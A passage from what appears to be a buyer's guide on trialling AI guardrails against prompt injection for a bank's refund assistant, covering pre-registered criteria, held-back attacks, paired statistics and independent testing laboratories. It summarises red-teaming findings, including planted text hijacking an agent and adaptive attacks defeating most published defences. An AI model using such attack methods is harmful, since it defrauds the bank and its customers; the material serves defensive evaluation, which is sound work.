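The bank has one advantage over a city because, as a private buyer, it can sign a confidentiality agreement. The vendor then need not fear that competitors will read its answers, though this does not help with facts that the model's developer withholds. But the agreement also stops the bank from sharing what it learns, and security chiefs told Hubback that peers are the source they rely on. Confidentiality might therefore get each buyer better answers but leave buyers as a group less informed. The coalition's researchers suggest that governments share their experience of products with each other, and the bank could try to keep the right to do the same.

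The form can still save time before a trial. If a guardrail vendor states that its product catches 95% of attacks, the bank can ask for the test inputs, the threshold and the false alarm rate. A vendor that has run a proper test can supply these within days, at least under a confidentiality agreement. If the vendor can't, the bank can leave its product out of the trial.

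## Running a trial on the buyer's own system

A trial is a time-limited test of one or more products on the buyer's own system before purchase. Until this point, vendors have chosen most of the attacks, metrics and settings. In a trial the buyer can choose them, but the vendor still knows far more about its product, and its engineers usually help install it. The buyer therefore needs a procedure that gives a usable answer even if those engineers do everything they can to win.

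Public guidance covers only part of how to run such a trial. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), introduces a draft four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own assessments. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is written partly for companies that deploy AI. It deals with automated benchmarks, which CAISI recommends when time or expertise is short but does not consider enough for every purpose. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, leaves out red teaming. A bank that wants to compare guardrails under attack therefore has to put together most of the procedure itself.

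### Pass criteria

The bank should settle its pass criteria before any vendor sees them. It might require a guardrail to prevent at least half of the wrongful refunds that the assistant pays without it, flag no more than 0.5% of harmless messages, add no more than 300 milliseconds to a reply, and take no more than six hours of staff time a day.

A vendor knows which measures make its product look good. If the bank has no written criteria, the vendor can wait for the results and then propose a metric on which it did well, or argue that the attacks it missed were unrealistic. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, describes the same habits among AI developers, who may report only the benchmarks on which a system does well or compare it with others only when it compares favourably. The paper proposes pre-registration, in which the evaluator writes down the goals, methods and metrics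 in advance. The evaluator can still change the plan, but must report every departure from it and the reason.

Their protocol is aimed particularly at small and medium-sized teams, and they suggest it could serve as the requirements in an evaluation contract. The case for it rests largely on evidence from medicine and psychology, where registering studies in advance tends to reduce false positives. A purchase differs from a scientific study, but both carry the temptation to choose the measure after seeing the data.

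### Harmless messages and held-back attacks

To measure false alarms, the bank can draw 4,000 messages at random from several weeks of real traffic and remove names and account numbers. The sample should include awkward messages, such as angry complaints and scam messages that customers paste in. Someone has to read all of them, because if a real attack is left in the sample, a product that correctly flags it will be marked as raising a false alarm.

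Vendors will ask for sample messages so that they can adjust their products, which is reasonable, since they would do the same after a sale. But they might adjust to the same messages the bank will use to score them. The bank can avoid this by giving them messages from June and testing on messages from July, which did not exist when the vendors finished adjusting. A much higher false alarm rate in July than in June suggests that the product was fitted too closely to the June sample.

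Attacks need more care because the bank has fewer of them. A vendor may offer its own collection, which saves work, but it has probably trained its product on those attacks and may have picked them because a rival misses them. If the bank uses such collections, it should report the results for each one separately. If each product does best only on its own vendor's attacks, the collections can't help the bank choose between products.

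The bank should write its own attacks from past fraud cases, give some to the vendors for tuning, and hold back the rest. A product that blocks 98% of the attacks its engineers have seen but only 84% of the others has been tuned too closely to the ones they saw. Keeping the held-back attacks secret is hard because many guardrails run on the vendor's servers, where an engineer could read a test message and add a rule the same day. The bank should therefore run these attacks only at the end, against all products on the same day, and treat them as known to the vendors from then on.

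A random half of one collection is a poor choice for the held-back part, as Fomin (2026) showed in *When Benchmarks Lie*. He trained attack detectors on 18 public datasets with 105,000 inputs and measured them by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input. Under ordinary cross-validation, in which training and test inputs come from the same datasets, one detector reached 0.996, ranking about one pair in 250 in the wrong order. Fomin then left out each dataset in turn, training the detector on the others and testing it on the one left out. The AUC fell to 0.912, or about one wrong pair in 11. For detectors built on four different language models, the gap between the two AUCs ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

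The detectors had partly learned to recognise where a text came from. A separate classifier could name an input's dataset 96.6% of the time, and since many of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text, the source often showed whether a text was an attack. Fomin works for Zenity, a vendor, and his detectors read a language model's internal activations, which most guardrails on sale probably do not, so the size of the gap may differ for other products. The bank should therefore hold back a whole source. For example, it could give the vendors attacks written by the fraud department and keep back everything written by an outside tester.

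### Configuration, repeat runs and records

Each vendor should get the same amount of time, perhaps a week, to set up its product using the June messages and the open attacks. The bank then freezes the version, the threshold, any custom rules, and whether the product receives the assistant's instructions along with the customer's message. That last choice changed the results considerably in Palit and Woods's test. The setup period also protects vendors from a buyer who installs a product badly and then blames it for the result.

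A vendor's engineers could give the bank a configuration that ordinary customers never get, such as a larger model or a slower, more thorough mode, or have a colleague watch the traffic and write rules as attacks arrive. To catch this, the bank can send the same 100 inputs every morning and compare the scores. If the scores move after the freeze, the vendor should explain what changed, though the cause may be innocent because some products update themselves. The bank can also buy an ordinary subscription and send it the same inputs, if the vendor's terms allow this kind of testing. Different scores would mean that the bank is testing a different product from the one customers buy.

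Because the assistant's answers vary, the bank needs to run each attack more than once. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports a test of an agent built on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, in which testers planted text in the agent's data to try to make it do five harmful things. The average success rate of the attacks rose from 57% with one attempt each to 80% with 25 attempts each. A vendor running its own demonstration can exploit the same randomness by repeating it until no attack succeeds. The bank should start the runs itself and keep all the results, and its plan should state in advance how many times each attack will run and how many successes count as a failure of the product.

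For every run, the bank records the attacks blocked, the false alarms, the delay and the staff time. The slowest replies are more informative than the average delay because they annoy customers most. The bank should also find out what happens when the guardrail takes too long to answer, because a product that then lets the message through unchecked will miss any attack in it. Staff time is the easiest record to distort, because the bank's own workload looks small if the vendor's engineers clear the alerts during the trial. The access log will show their accounts, and the bank should add their hours to its own, since its staff will have to do that work after the purchase.

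### Two baselines without a product

The bank should run the same attacks and messages through its assistant with no guardrail, the control that CSET suggests. A vendor that measures this baseline can make it look worse than it is, for instance by attacking the bare model without the bank's instructions and limits. With its own baseline, the bank will notice if the vendor's "before" figure is much worse.

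The other baseline, which vendors have little reason to suggest, is the assistant with tighter permissions. David C recommends judging a system that uses tools by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. For the refund assistant, that attacker would be a fraudster who can issue refunds. The obvious response is to limit those refunds, so the bank tests a version with the $50 cap on automatic refunds.

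### A paired comparison of two products

Suppose products A and B reach the end of the trial, and A blocks 380 of the 400 held-back attacks while B blocks 368. Because both products faced the same attacks, the bank can count the attacks that only one of them blocked.

| | B blocked | B missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A blocked** | 358 | 22 |
| **A missed** | 10 | 10 |

The 358 attacks that both blocked and the 10 that both missed are no help in telling the products apart. That leaves 32 disagreements, of which A won 22 and B won 10. If the products were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test gives the probability that 32 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 22 to 10 in either direction:

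2 × [C(32,0) + C(32,1) + … + C(32,10)] / 2^32 ≈ 0.050.

A's lead is right at the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance. Two equally good products would produce a gap this large about one time in 20. Analyzing the results as if each product had faced its own 400 attacks would give a p-value of about 0.09, so using the same attacks for both makes the test more sensitive without requiring more attacks.

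A small leak could account for the evidence that A is better. If A's engineers had seen six of the 22 attacks that only A blocked, and A would otherwise have missed them, the split without the leak would have been 16 to 10 and the probability about 0.33, which is no evidence of a difference. The evidence for A would also be weaker than a probability of 0.05 normally indicates if the attacks included rewordings of the same few frauds.

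The difference in false alarms is much clearer. On the 4,000 harmless messages, A flags 60 and B flags 12, a gap far too large to be luck. At 50,000 messages a day, A would raise 750 false alarms and B 150. If an employee needs two minutes for each, A takes 25 hours of staff time a day and B takes five.

To choose, the bank has to put a price on each kind of error. Suppose staff time costs $30 an hour, so that a false alarm costs $1, and fraudsters again make 400 attempts a month to obtain $150. The assistant pays out on 96 of the 400 attempts with no guardrail, 8 with A and 11 with B. Reviewing refunds above $50 takes an employee two hours a day, and fraudsters respond by asking for $50, succeeding as often as before. These figures exclude the price of the products.

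| Set-up | Wrongful refunds a month | Refund losses | Staff cost | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No product | 96 | $14,400 | $0 | $14,400 |
| $50 limit, no product | 96 | $4,800 | $1,800 | $6,600 |
| Product A | 8 | $1,200 | $22,500 | $23,700 |
| Product B | 11 | $1,650 | $4,500 | $6,150 |
| $50 limit and product B | 11 | $550 | $6,300 | $6,850 |

Product A has the higher detection rate, but it would cost the bank more than having no guardrail. Product B would cost $450 a month less than the $50 limit before its licence fee, which would probably exceed $450. On these figures, the bank should set the limit and buy neither product.

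With other costs, the answer changes. A prevents three more successful attacks a month than B and raises about 18,000 more false alarms, so it is the better of the two only if

3 × (cost of a successful attack) > 18,000 × (cost of a false alarm).

At $1 for a false alarm, A is worth its extra alerts only if a successful attack costs the bank more than $6,000. A refund costs far less, but if the same assistant could reveal another customer's transactions, compensation and regulatory trouble might well cost more. The bank would want a larger trial first, since a difference of three successes in 400 attacks could easily be luck. If it had counted the 12 extra attacks that A blocked instead of the three extra successes that A prevented, the break-even cost would have come out at $1,500, overstating A's benefit fourfold.

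The comparison also holds only at the thresholds the vendors chose. With a stricter threshold, B might block as many attacks as A and raise fewer false alarms. If the bank has recorded the scores as well as the verdicts, it can check this without another trial, as long as it uses the June messages to choose the new threshold and the July messages to test it.

### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

The 400 attacks are a fixed test set, like Lakera's PINT. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees each result and adjusts to the defence. A fixed test is inexpensive, runs the same attacks on every product, and is a fair guide to opportunists who copy an attack from a website and give up when it fails. A determined attacker drops the attacks that fail and builds on those that nearly worked. Only an adaptive test includes that process, so only an adaptive test gives information about such an attacker.

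CAISI measured how much this matters on the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and red teamers from the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the agent's tasks, and tested them on held-back tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces they weren't designed for, including a bank. The model is now old, but a buyer who had seen only the 11% figure would have greatly underestimated how vulnerable the agent was.

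Defences show the same pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025, presented at USENIX Security 2026), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. These were mainly research defences, so we can only infer that commercial guardrails would do as badly. The inference seems fair because the 12 included the free detectors from Protect AI and Meta that appear in vendors' rankings, and one commercial product, Google's Model Armor. Attacks succeeded against Model Armor more than 90% of the time too.

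The experiment tested detectors under harsher conditions than most buyers face. The automated attacker could see each detector's confidence score, which a bank's customer cannot. The researchers also did not limit its computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. The team included Schulhoff and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, none of whom has an obvious interest in favouring guardrail vendors.

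### What the NIST proof adds

NIST has gone further and claims that no fixed set of guardrails can resist every attack. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes this claim by adapting Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Apostol Vassilev is a senior scientist at NIST, and IEEE Security & Privacy published the final version of his paper in May 2026.

The proof treats a guardrail as a finite checker that can prove statements about prompts. For a prompt that the policy should block, take the statement "every program that prints this prompt is longer than *n* bits". This is true of infinitely many prompts, because infinitely many should be blocked and only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer. Suppose the checker could prove the statement for one of them. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a case, and print the prompt. Apart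 from a fixed part, that program needs only about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, so for large *n* it is shorter than *n* bits. This contradicts the proved statement that no program that short can print the prompt. For large *n*, the checker therefore cannot prove the statement for any prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

This argument seems to prove less than the paper claims. The statement that the checker cannot prove is about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful, yet the paper concludes directly from it that some adversarial prompts evade any policy. A guardrail that blocks every message is also finite, and no attack gets past it, so the conclusion could hold at most for guardrails that have to let harmless messages through. Vassilev extends the theorem to real systems, which accept prompts of limited length, but these have a finite number of possible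 prompts, and the practical obstacle is that nobody has the resources to test them all.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves related limits for a gatekeeper that must approve or reject programs written by an AI agent. Pérez-Acle describes the theorems as worst-case statements that give no probability of harm. In his simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came from adversarial programs, not typical ones. The bank cannot tell from such impossibility theorems whether A or B is better, or whether either will fail this year.

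The practical advice attached to the NIST result is sound even without the theorem, because the test results and David C's argument about rephrasing also support it. Vassilev recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrail against them, and limiting the damage when one succeeds. In NIST's announcement of the paper, he describes the goal as a state in which finding a new exploit takes more resources than attackers can spend. A trial result can therefore go out of date, and the bank should repeat a smaller adaptive test after every major update. Vassilev's goal is also a reason to record how much work it takes to break each product.

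Measuring how much work an attacker must do lets a trial rank products even if adaptive attackers break all of them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest hosted by Gray Swan, which sells AI security, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They broke every model at least once, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models. The contestants attacked models, not guardrails, but there is no clear reason why guardrails could not be ranked in the same way.

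In the contest, attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. So if the bank's tester develops attacks only against the weaker product and then tries them on the stronger one, the stronger one will look safer than it is.

### Options for a buyer without experts

A bank with no security researchers can hire a tester on a budget fixed in advance. It might give the tester the same access as an ordinary logged-in customer and pay for five days on each product, at a daily rate so that the tester gains nothing from exaggerating or hiding a finding. The tester should not sell guardrails. They should also alternate between the products, because otherwise the skills they learned on the first would make the second look weaker. The bank records how many hours the tester takes to get the first wrongful refund and how many different attacks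 succeed, and it reruns each successful attack against the other product.

A small budget is probably better spent on a human tester than on another automated tool. In the scenarios where Nasr and colleagues compared the two, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human contestants collectively succeeded every time. But there were more than 500 contestants, and one hired tester will find less. If the tester finds nothing in five days, the bank has learned only that this person did not find a successful attack in that time.

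The buyer can use the tester's hours in the economic comparison that Vassilev suggests. If the tester charges $200 an hour and needs 10 hours to break A and 30 to break B, breaking A costs about $2,000 and breaking B about $6,000. A fraudster who gains $150 per refund needs 40 refunds to recover the $6,000, or 120 with the $50 limit. A limit on refunds per customer would also force the fraudster to use many accounts. One tester's hours are a rough measure, but they let the buyer compare the guardrail and the payment limits in dollars.

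Buyers can also share a trial. Few of the security chiefs Hubback interviewed paid much for testing, but five banks that each contributed $10,000 could hire a tester for $50,000. They can share the attacks because fraudsters use much the same tricks on all of them. Each bank should measure false alarms on its own customers' messages, which takes more patience than expertise. All five should run the held-back attacks on the same day, since a vendor that sees them at one bank could prepare for them at the others.

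A shared trial would need someone to keep the attacks secret and run the test, which a trade association could do. NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme is a precedent. Developers volunteer their models for testing on unpublished data in a closed environment, with NIST as the neutral host. The programme is in its initial phase and tests models, not guardrails. Vendors would also have to let the banks compare results, which some contracts may not allow.

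Narrowing the deployment takes the least expertise. The assistant could prepare a refund for an employee to approve, or only answer questions about the logged-in customer's own account. This approach agrees with the constructive part of Pérez-Acle's paper. A gatekeeper cannot correctly classify every possible program, but it can work from a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. His proofs concern programs, not conversations, but a short list of permitted actions follows the same idea. The bank does not need to recognise every fraudulent message if the assistant cannot do anything useful to a fraudster.

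A shorter list of actions also makes the trial smaller. The tester only has to try to make the assistant do something that is not on the list, and the bank can check its payment and access logs to see whether the attempt worked. If an attacker would gain nothing from the listed actions, the bank may not need either product.

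## Relying on an independent testing laboratory

A bank that cannot run its own trial can read the results of a testing laboratory, which runs the same attacks on competing products and publishes what it finds. But someone has to pay for the test. Suppose a comparison of guardrails costs $500,000 and is worth $5,000 to each of 1,000 buyers. It is worth ten times its cost to the buyers as a group, but each can wait for the others to pay and then read the report. A single vendor has more reason to pay, since a good result may be worth millions to it. Laboratories therefore tend to depend on vendors for money as well as for products to test.

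### Antivirus testing and the NSS Labs lawsuits

Antivirus companies and their testers had argued for years about whose malware samples were realistic. In 2008 vendors, testers and academics founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) to agree on how to test, so its members included companies whose products the testers would score.

A dispute over Cylance, which sold antivirus software built on machine learning, showed how much a test's results depend on who picks the samples. In late 2016 Cylance gave an engineer at a prospective customer 48 files for comparing products. Cylance's software flagged all 48, and its rivals missed some. When the engineer examined the files, he found that seven were not malware. After the press reported this in 2017, Cylance explained that it altered known malware so that products could not just recognise it, and that some files may have stopped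 working as a result. Altering samples is a fair way to test, and the explanation may be true, but the test still counted Cylance's false alarms on those seven files as correct detections.

The security company CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs, a laboratory in Texas, for private tests, then fell out with it over its methods. In February 2017 CrowdStrike asked a federal court in Delaware to stop NSS Labs from publishing a test of Falcon, CrowdStrike's main product. It argued that the laboratory had obtained Falcon through a reseller, against the licence terms, and had not tested it properly. The judge refused, and NSS Labs published the report, which gave Falcon a "Caution" rating. When the companies settled in 2019, NSS Labs withdrew its assessment and acknowledged that the test was incomplete and that Falcon's prevention features had not been properly switched on.

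The case left laboratories with an awkward choice. They can ask the vendor for permission, which it can refuse, or test without permission, in which case they may configure the product badly and buyers may rely for two years on a rating that turns out to be wrong.

In September 2018 NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO under competition law. It accused the vendors of using AMTSO's new testing standard to shut out laboratories that did not follow it, and of writing licence terms that banned tests they had not approved. AMTSO said its standard was voluntary. NSS Labs dropped the case in 2019, so no court decided whether the vendors had broken the law.

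A private equity company took over NSS Labs in 2019 and closed it in 2020, according to a Futuriom article that NSS Labs reprints on its website. The laboratory blamed the pandemic, so the closure is poor evidence that vendors can drive a tester out of business.

The old NSS Labs tried to earn money from buyers. MESA's *NSS Labs Shares Intrusion Prevention Test Results* describes a test of eight network security products whose effectiveness ranged from 25% to nearly 100%. NSS Labs announced that four had earned "Recommended", two "Neutral" and two "Caution", but not which products had earned which rating, and it offered a separate report on each product. This gave buyers a reason to pay for the research, but those who didn't pay couldn't tell which well-known products had tested badly.

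### MITRE's tests and the vendors that left

MITRE, the American non-profit that Palit and Woods proposed as a host for guardrail tests, publishes its test results without scores or rankings. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, which began in 2018, testers imitate a known hacking group step by step on a network that the vendor's product protects. MITRE records whether the product detected each step and how specific its alert was. Vendors pay to take part.

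MITRE let vendors choose what to count and calculate their own scores. After the 2024 round, Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks each advertised 100% detection by some measure. Microsoft counted stages of the attack, while Palo Alto Networks counted steps for which its product had named the exact technique. All three claims could therefore be accurate, but a buyer who wanted to compare them had to go back to the records and apply one measure to all three.

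The same three companies stayed out of the 2025 round. Microsoft said it wanted to put its resources into its own security programme and new products, and the other two gave similar reasons. Preparing for an evaluation takes engineers away from other work. MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, replied that MITRE had tried to make each round harder, and promised to revive a vendor forum in 2026. Participation fell from about 30 vendors in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025.

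Their reasons are plausible, but these vendors also had an incentive to leave. A famous vendor gains little from another good result and could lose a lot from a bad one, especially as the test gets harder. An unknown vendor has more to gain. A hard voluntary test is therefore likely to lose its best-known vendors first, and most buyers want to compare those vendors' products. The forum may bring them back, but it also gives them more influence over the next test.

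### What AMTSO's approval covers

AMTSO still oversees tests of security products, including one of AI guardrails. Its updates, such as the one from May (AMTSO, 2026), describe how a laboratory gives public notice of a test, vendors comment in one phase before the results and another after, and AMTSO then reports on whether the laboratory followed AMTSO's standard.

John Hawes, AMTSO's chief operating officer, says the standard is meant to show whether a laboratory applied its method equally to every product. He said this in an announcement by SecureIQLab (2026), another laboratory in Texas, about a test of 12 cloud firewalls. Laboratories remain responsible for their own test plans, and a test can treat every product equally and still use attacks that no criminal would send.

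The standard also allows a laboratory to leave vendors out of the published results. AMTSO (2025) reviewed a test of antivirus products by the laboratory MRG Effitas. After the dispute phase, Trend Micro objected to the choice of product tested and asked to be removed under the laboratory's opt-out policy. MRG Effitas agreed, and the final report covered the seven remaining vendors. AMTSO still confirmed that the test complied with the standard. Trend Micro may have had a good reason, since testing the wrong product would mislead readers, but its removal meant that readers of the final report could not compare it with the other vendors.

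Timing determines how much a buyer can infer from a missing name. Suppose half the products are bad, and vendors who have seen their scores withdraw one in five good products and three in five bad ones. The chance that a missing product is bad is then

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%.

If vendors have to decide whether to take part before the test and do not know how well their products work, as Grigg believes, good and bad products will drop out equally often. The chance that a missing product is good stays at 50%, so a buyer learns nothing from its absence. A laboratory that lets vendors refuse only before testing starts loses some participants, but its published results are a fairer sample. A buyer can look for the opt-out deadline in the test plan.

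### The revived NSS Labs

NSS Labs has reopened under Vikram Phatak, who ran the original company. According to NSS Labs (2026), it grew out of a European laboratory that Bob Walder founded in 1991 and whose assets Phatak bought in 2007. Walder rejoined in March 2026 as an analyst.

The new company's November 2025 firewall test is good evidence that it will criticise large vendors. It gave "Caution" ratings to Cisco, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, and the seven firewalls scored between 46% and 99.6% for security effectiveness. Most blocked more than 99% of undisguised malware and exploits (attacks on known software flaws). The difference in scores came from evasion, in which an attacker disguises attack traffic. Fortinet missed one type of evasion and scored 60% on the evasion part, Cisco missed one and scored 40%, and Palo Alto Networks failed in two categories and scored zero.

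NSS Labs weights evasion heavily because one successful disguise can let through a whole class of attacks. This reason is sensible and resembles David C's argument about rephrased prompts. But the laboratory chose this weighting, and the three companies might have done well under a different one.

Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks issued fixes, and 20 days after the first report NSS Labs had raised both to "Recommended". The test therefore improved products that many companies already use, which no private trial at a bank would have done. The retest is weaker evidence of how the products would handle new evasions, because by then the vendors knew which evasions had worked in the first test.

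Phatak heads both NSS Labs and the non-profit CyberRatings.org, which publishes these firewall reports for free. Free reports help buyers more than the old anonymous ratings did, but they bring in no money from readers. NSS Labs also sells Minion, a private testing service, to companies, service providers and security vendors. A vendor could use private tests to find and repair weaknesses, or it could order several and show customers only the best result. A buyer who receives a private report should ask how many others the vendor has.

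### How NSS Labs wrote its AI test

On 18 March, NSS Labs (2026) published two white papers about guardrails and similar products, which it calls "AI Protection Systems". One is on the risks and the other is on the questions buyers should ask. NSS Labs developed both with Amazon Web Services (AWS), F5, Microsoft and other companies it did not name in its announcement. The three named companies all sell guardrails. Agent Security Index's directory *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* (2026) lists Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Microsoft's Prompt Shields and F5's AI Guardrails.

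NSS Labs' *Why Enterprises Need a Better Way to Evaluate AI Security* summarises the papers' main argument, that controls outside the model determine whether a company can run AI safely. It counts limits on access and tool use among those controls, so the argument is compatible with David C's advice. The argument is also convenient for companies that sell controls outside the model. A bank might draw up a different list of questions, beginning with whether it needs a product at all.

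On 23 March, NSS Labs (2026) named Keysight Technologies as lead partner, announced seven test areas, and offered a draft of its test method to any company or vendor that wanted to comment. Keysight sells test equipment, so it benefits if more companies test, whichever guardrail performs best. The next day, the laboratory announced that Dominick Delfino, who most recently led cybersecurity sales at Google Cloud, would advise it and help increase its sales.

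NSS Labs (2026) released the method on 28 April and accepted comments on it until 15 May. It covers eight areas:

- resistance to prompt injection
- prevention of data theft
- resilience of the system
- accuracy in enforcing policies
- security of agents and their tools
- logging and auditing
- performance and scale
- integration with different models, which was not among the seven areas in March

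The laboratory says it worked "behind the scenes with the major players" to define the method. Vendors know things about their products that a tester needs, and without their comments a laboratory may make mistakes like the one with Falcon. Buyers could also comment, but an ordinary buyer would spend days studying a technical document to improve a test that mostly helps others. A vendor could gain large sales from a change that raises its product's score. An open comment period is therefore likely to attract more vendors than buyers unless the laboratory recruits buyers.

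Vendors do not see all the test cases in advance, which makes it harder for them to prepare for particular attacks. However, the phrase "not given full visibility" does not specify how much they do see. NSS Labs promises hundreds of thousands of attack variations, but buyers would learn more from the number of separate techniques.

The more important choice is which requirements to apply to each product. NSS Labs tests each product against the features its vendor publicly documents, and says it does not expect any vendor to cover the whole method. This approach is fair to specialised products and penalises vendors that advertise features that don't work, but it also lets vendors decide which parts of the test apply to them.

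Suppose guardrail A claims to cover all eight areas and scores 90% in seven of them but only 40% on agents and tools. Guardrail B makes no claim about agents and tools and scores 88% in the other seven. B has the higher average, 88% against 83.75%, but agents and tools matter most for the bank's refund assistant, and B may offer no protection there at all. NSS Labs says it does not aim to name a single winner and will highlight which features each product supports, which should help. Buyers, or vendors' marketing departments, could still calculate the averages, as they did with MITRE's records.

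The laboratory had started testing by the spring and expected to publish final reports later in 2026. When it announced the method, it did not name the participants or explain who would pay for the tests. On 30 June its news page showed no results for AI products. The newest test report there was NSS Labs' *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026).

The Zscaler report from NSS Labs, for example, covers one product, a cloud service that filters companies' internet traffic. NSS Labs planned to add competitors over the following months. Until it does, buyers have nothing to compare Zscaler's score of 98.85% to. However, the laboratory used the product's recommended or default settings, which protects buyers from results that depend on special tuning.

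NSS Labs also published counts, which let a reader check the percentages. The report gives an exploit block rate of 99.05%, or 311 of 317, but 311 of 317 is 98.1%. The count is probably a misprint for 314, which would give 99.05% and also fits the reported 98.26% for low-severity exploits. The error makes little difference to Zscaler's result, but a buyer could not have noticed it if NSS Labs had published only percentages.

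### SecureIQLab's competing test

SecureIQLab announced its own guardrail test on 25 March in *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026). The laboratory says that it pays for the test itself and that no vendor commissioned it or influences the method or results. This is a clearer statement about funding than NSS Labs has made about its AI test, but SecureIQLab does not explain in the announcement how it recovers the cost.

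Vendors still have a say under AMTSO's procedure, which SecureIQLab's test follows. The laboratory's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) lets vendors review and dispute results, and it includes an opt-out policy. It also lists the vendors the laboratory considered, so a buyer can compare that list with the final report to see who is missing.

The test has 24 attack scenarios and eight for false alarms. Including false alarms is a clear improvement on many vendors' comparisons. Products lose points if they block an attack without recording it, because the security team would not know about it. The table matches the scenarios to the failures that worried the bank.

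| Failure at the bank | Scenario in SecureIQLab's plan |
| --- | --- |
| Assistant insults a customer | toxic and harmful content |
| Assistant leaks its system prompt | three scenarios on extracting and using the prompt |
| Customer talks it into a refund that the bank does not owe | direct prompt injection and excessive agency, in part |
| Hidden text in a forwarded receipt redirects a refund | indirect prompt injection |
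| Assistant reveals another customer's transactions | leaks between sessions |
| Guardrail blocks a customer who reports a scam | false alarms on quoted malicious text |
| Assistant pays a refund twice by mistake | none |

This is much closer to the bank's list than the default scope of the vendor that offered to test the assistant. But the attacks that could cost the bank refunds or expose customers' transactions fall mainly under four of the 24 scenarios. The others include invented academic citations and database commands written by the model, which matter to other buyers. If every scenario counted equally, a product could fail all four and still score 20/24, or 83%. The bank should read the results by scenario and ignore the total.

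The plan also excludes firewalls built only for AI agents. SecureIQLab will check whether a product stops unsafe calls to a plugin, but not how it controls a whole agent system. This limit makes the products easier to compare but leaves out some that might suit an assistant that pays out money.

The two laboratories have made nearly opposite choices about vendors.

| | NSS Labs | SecureIQLab |
| --- | --- | --- |
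| Vendors' part in the method | worked on it with leading vendors | says vendors had no influence |
| Who pays | not stated in the AI announcements | says it pays for everything |
| What each product faces | tests of the features its vendor documents | the same framework for every product |
| Expected results | later in 2026 | July 2026 |

SecureIQLab planned to start active testing on 18 May and open disputes on 22 June. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) gives 20 July as the planned publication date.

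SecureIQLab has already published one set of prompt injection results, as part of a test of cloud services that protect websites. It reports that nine of the 12 products scored 100% and the lowest scored 35%. It did not count these results towards the overall security score, so a buyer who looked only at that score would not see which products were weak against prompt injection.

The nine perfect scores do not show which of those products is best, or that any of them would stop an attacker who adapts. Palit and Woods found that commercial guardrails missed many fixed attacks, so the most likely explanation for the perfect scores is that SecureIQLab's prompt injections were easier. The test still exposed the product that scored 35%, which is useful to anyone about to buy it.

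### Laboratory results as advertising

Vendors often publicise laboratory results selectively. Check Point's *Prevention-First Security for AI* leads with "Highest security effectiveness at 99.59%" from NSS Labs. That figure comes from the 2025 firewall test, which used malware, exploits and evasions. It is a good result for a firewall, but it does not measure whether a guardrail can stop a prompt injection, and a reader could easily mistake it for an AI security score.

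Palo Alto Networks' *SECUREIQLAB REPORT* announces that the company "dominates testing" of cloud firewalls. It says the company was among "only eight vendors" to pass a resilience test, but SecureIQLab tested 12 products, so two-thirds of them passed. Within about a year, Palo Alto Networks left MITRE's evaluation, received and then cleared a "Caution" rating from NSS Labs, and advertised SecureIQLab's result. Each step may have had a good reason, but a buyer who saw only the advertisement would know about one of the three tests.

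Akamai claims in *Compare WAAP vendor efficacy data in this 2025 report* that it "beat Cloudflare by 40%" in a SecureIQLab test of website protection. This could mean scores of 98% and 70%, since 98 is 40% more than 70, or scores of 98% and 58%, which are 40 points apart. The buyer has to open the laboratory's report to find out which is meant.

These advertisements also help laboratories that publish good results, because a vendor that can use a result to sell products has more reason to cooperate with the next test. Neither laboratory seems to give every vendor a high score, though. Published scores in firewall tests ranged from 46% to 99.6% at NSS Labs and from 36% to 98.5% at SecureIQLab.

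### Benchmarks written by a group

A consortium can also write a test, instead of a laboratory. MLCommons, a group of technology companies and researchers, released an early version of a jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. It puts the same harmful requests to a model in plain form and again with jailbreaks, then measures how much the share of safe answers falls. No single company controls the questions, and members can object if one of them tries to bias the test. But some members also develop the models that such a benchmark scores, and a consortium may find it easiest to agree on a test that makes nobody look bad.

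The drop in safe answers under jailbreaks can also mislead buyers. A model whose safe answers fall from 95% to 75% loses 20 points. Another that falls from 60% to 55% loses only five and looks more resilient, although it is less safe both with and without jailbreaks. A buyer should look at the percentage of safe answers under jailbreaks as well as the size of the drop.

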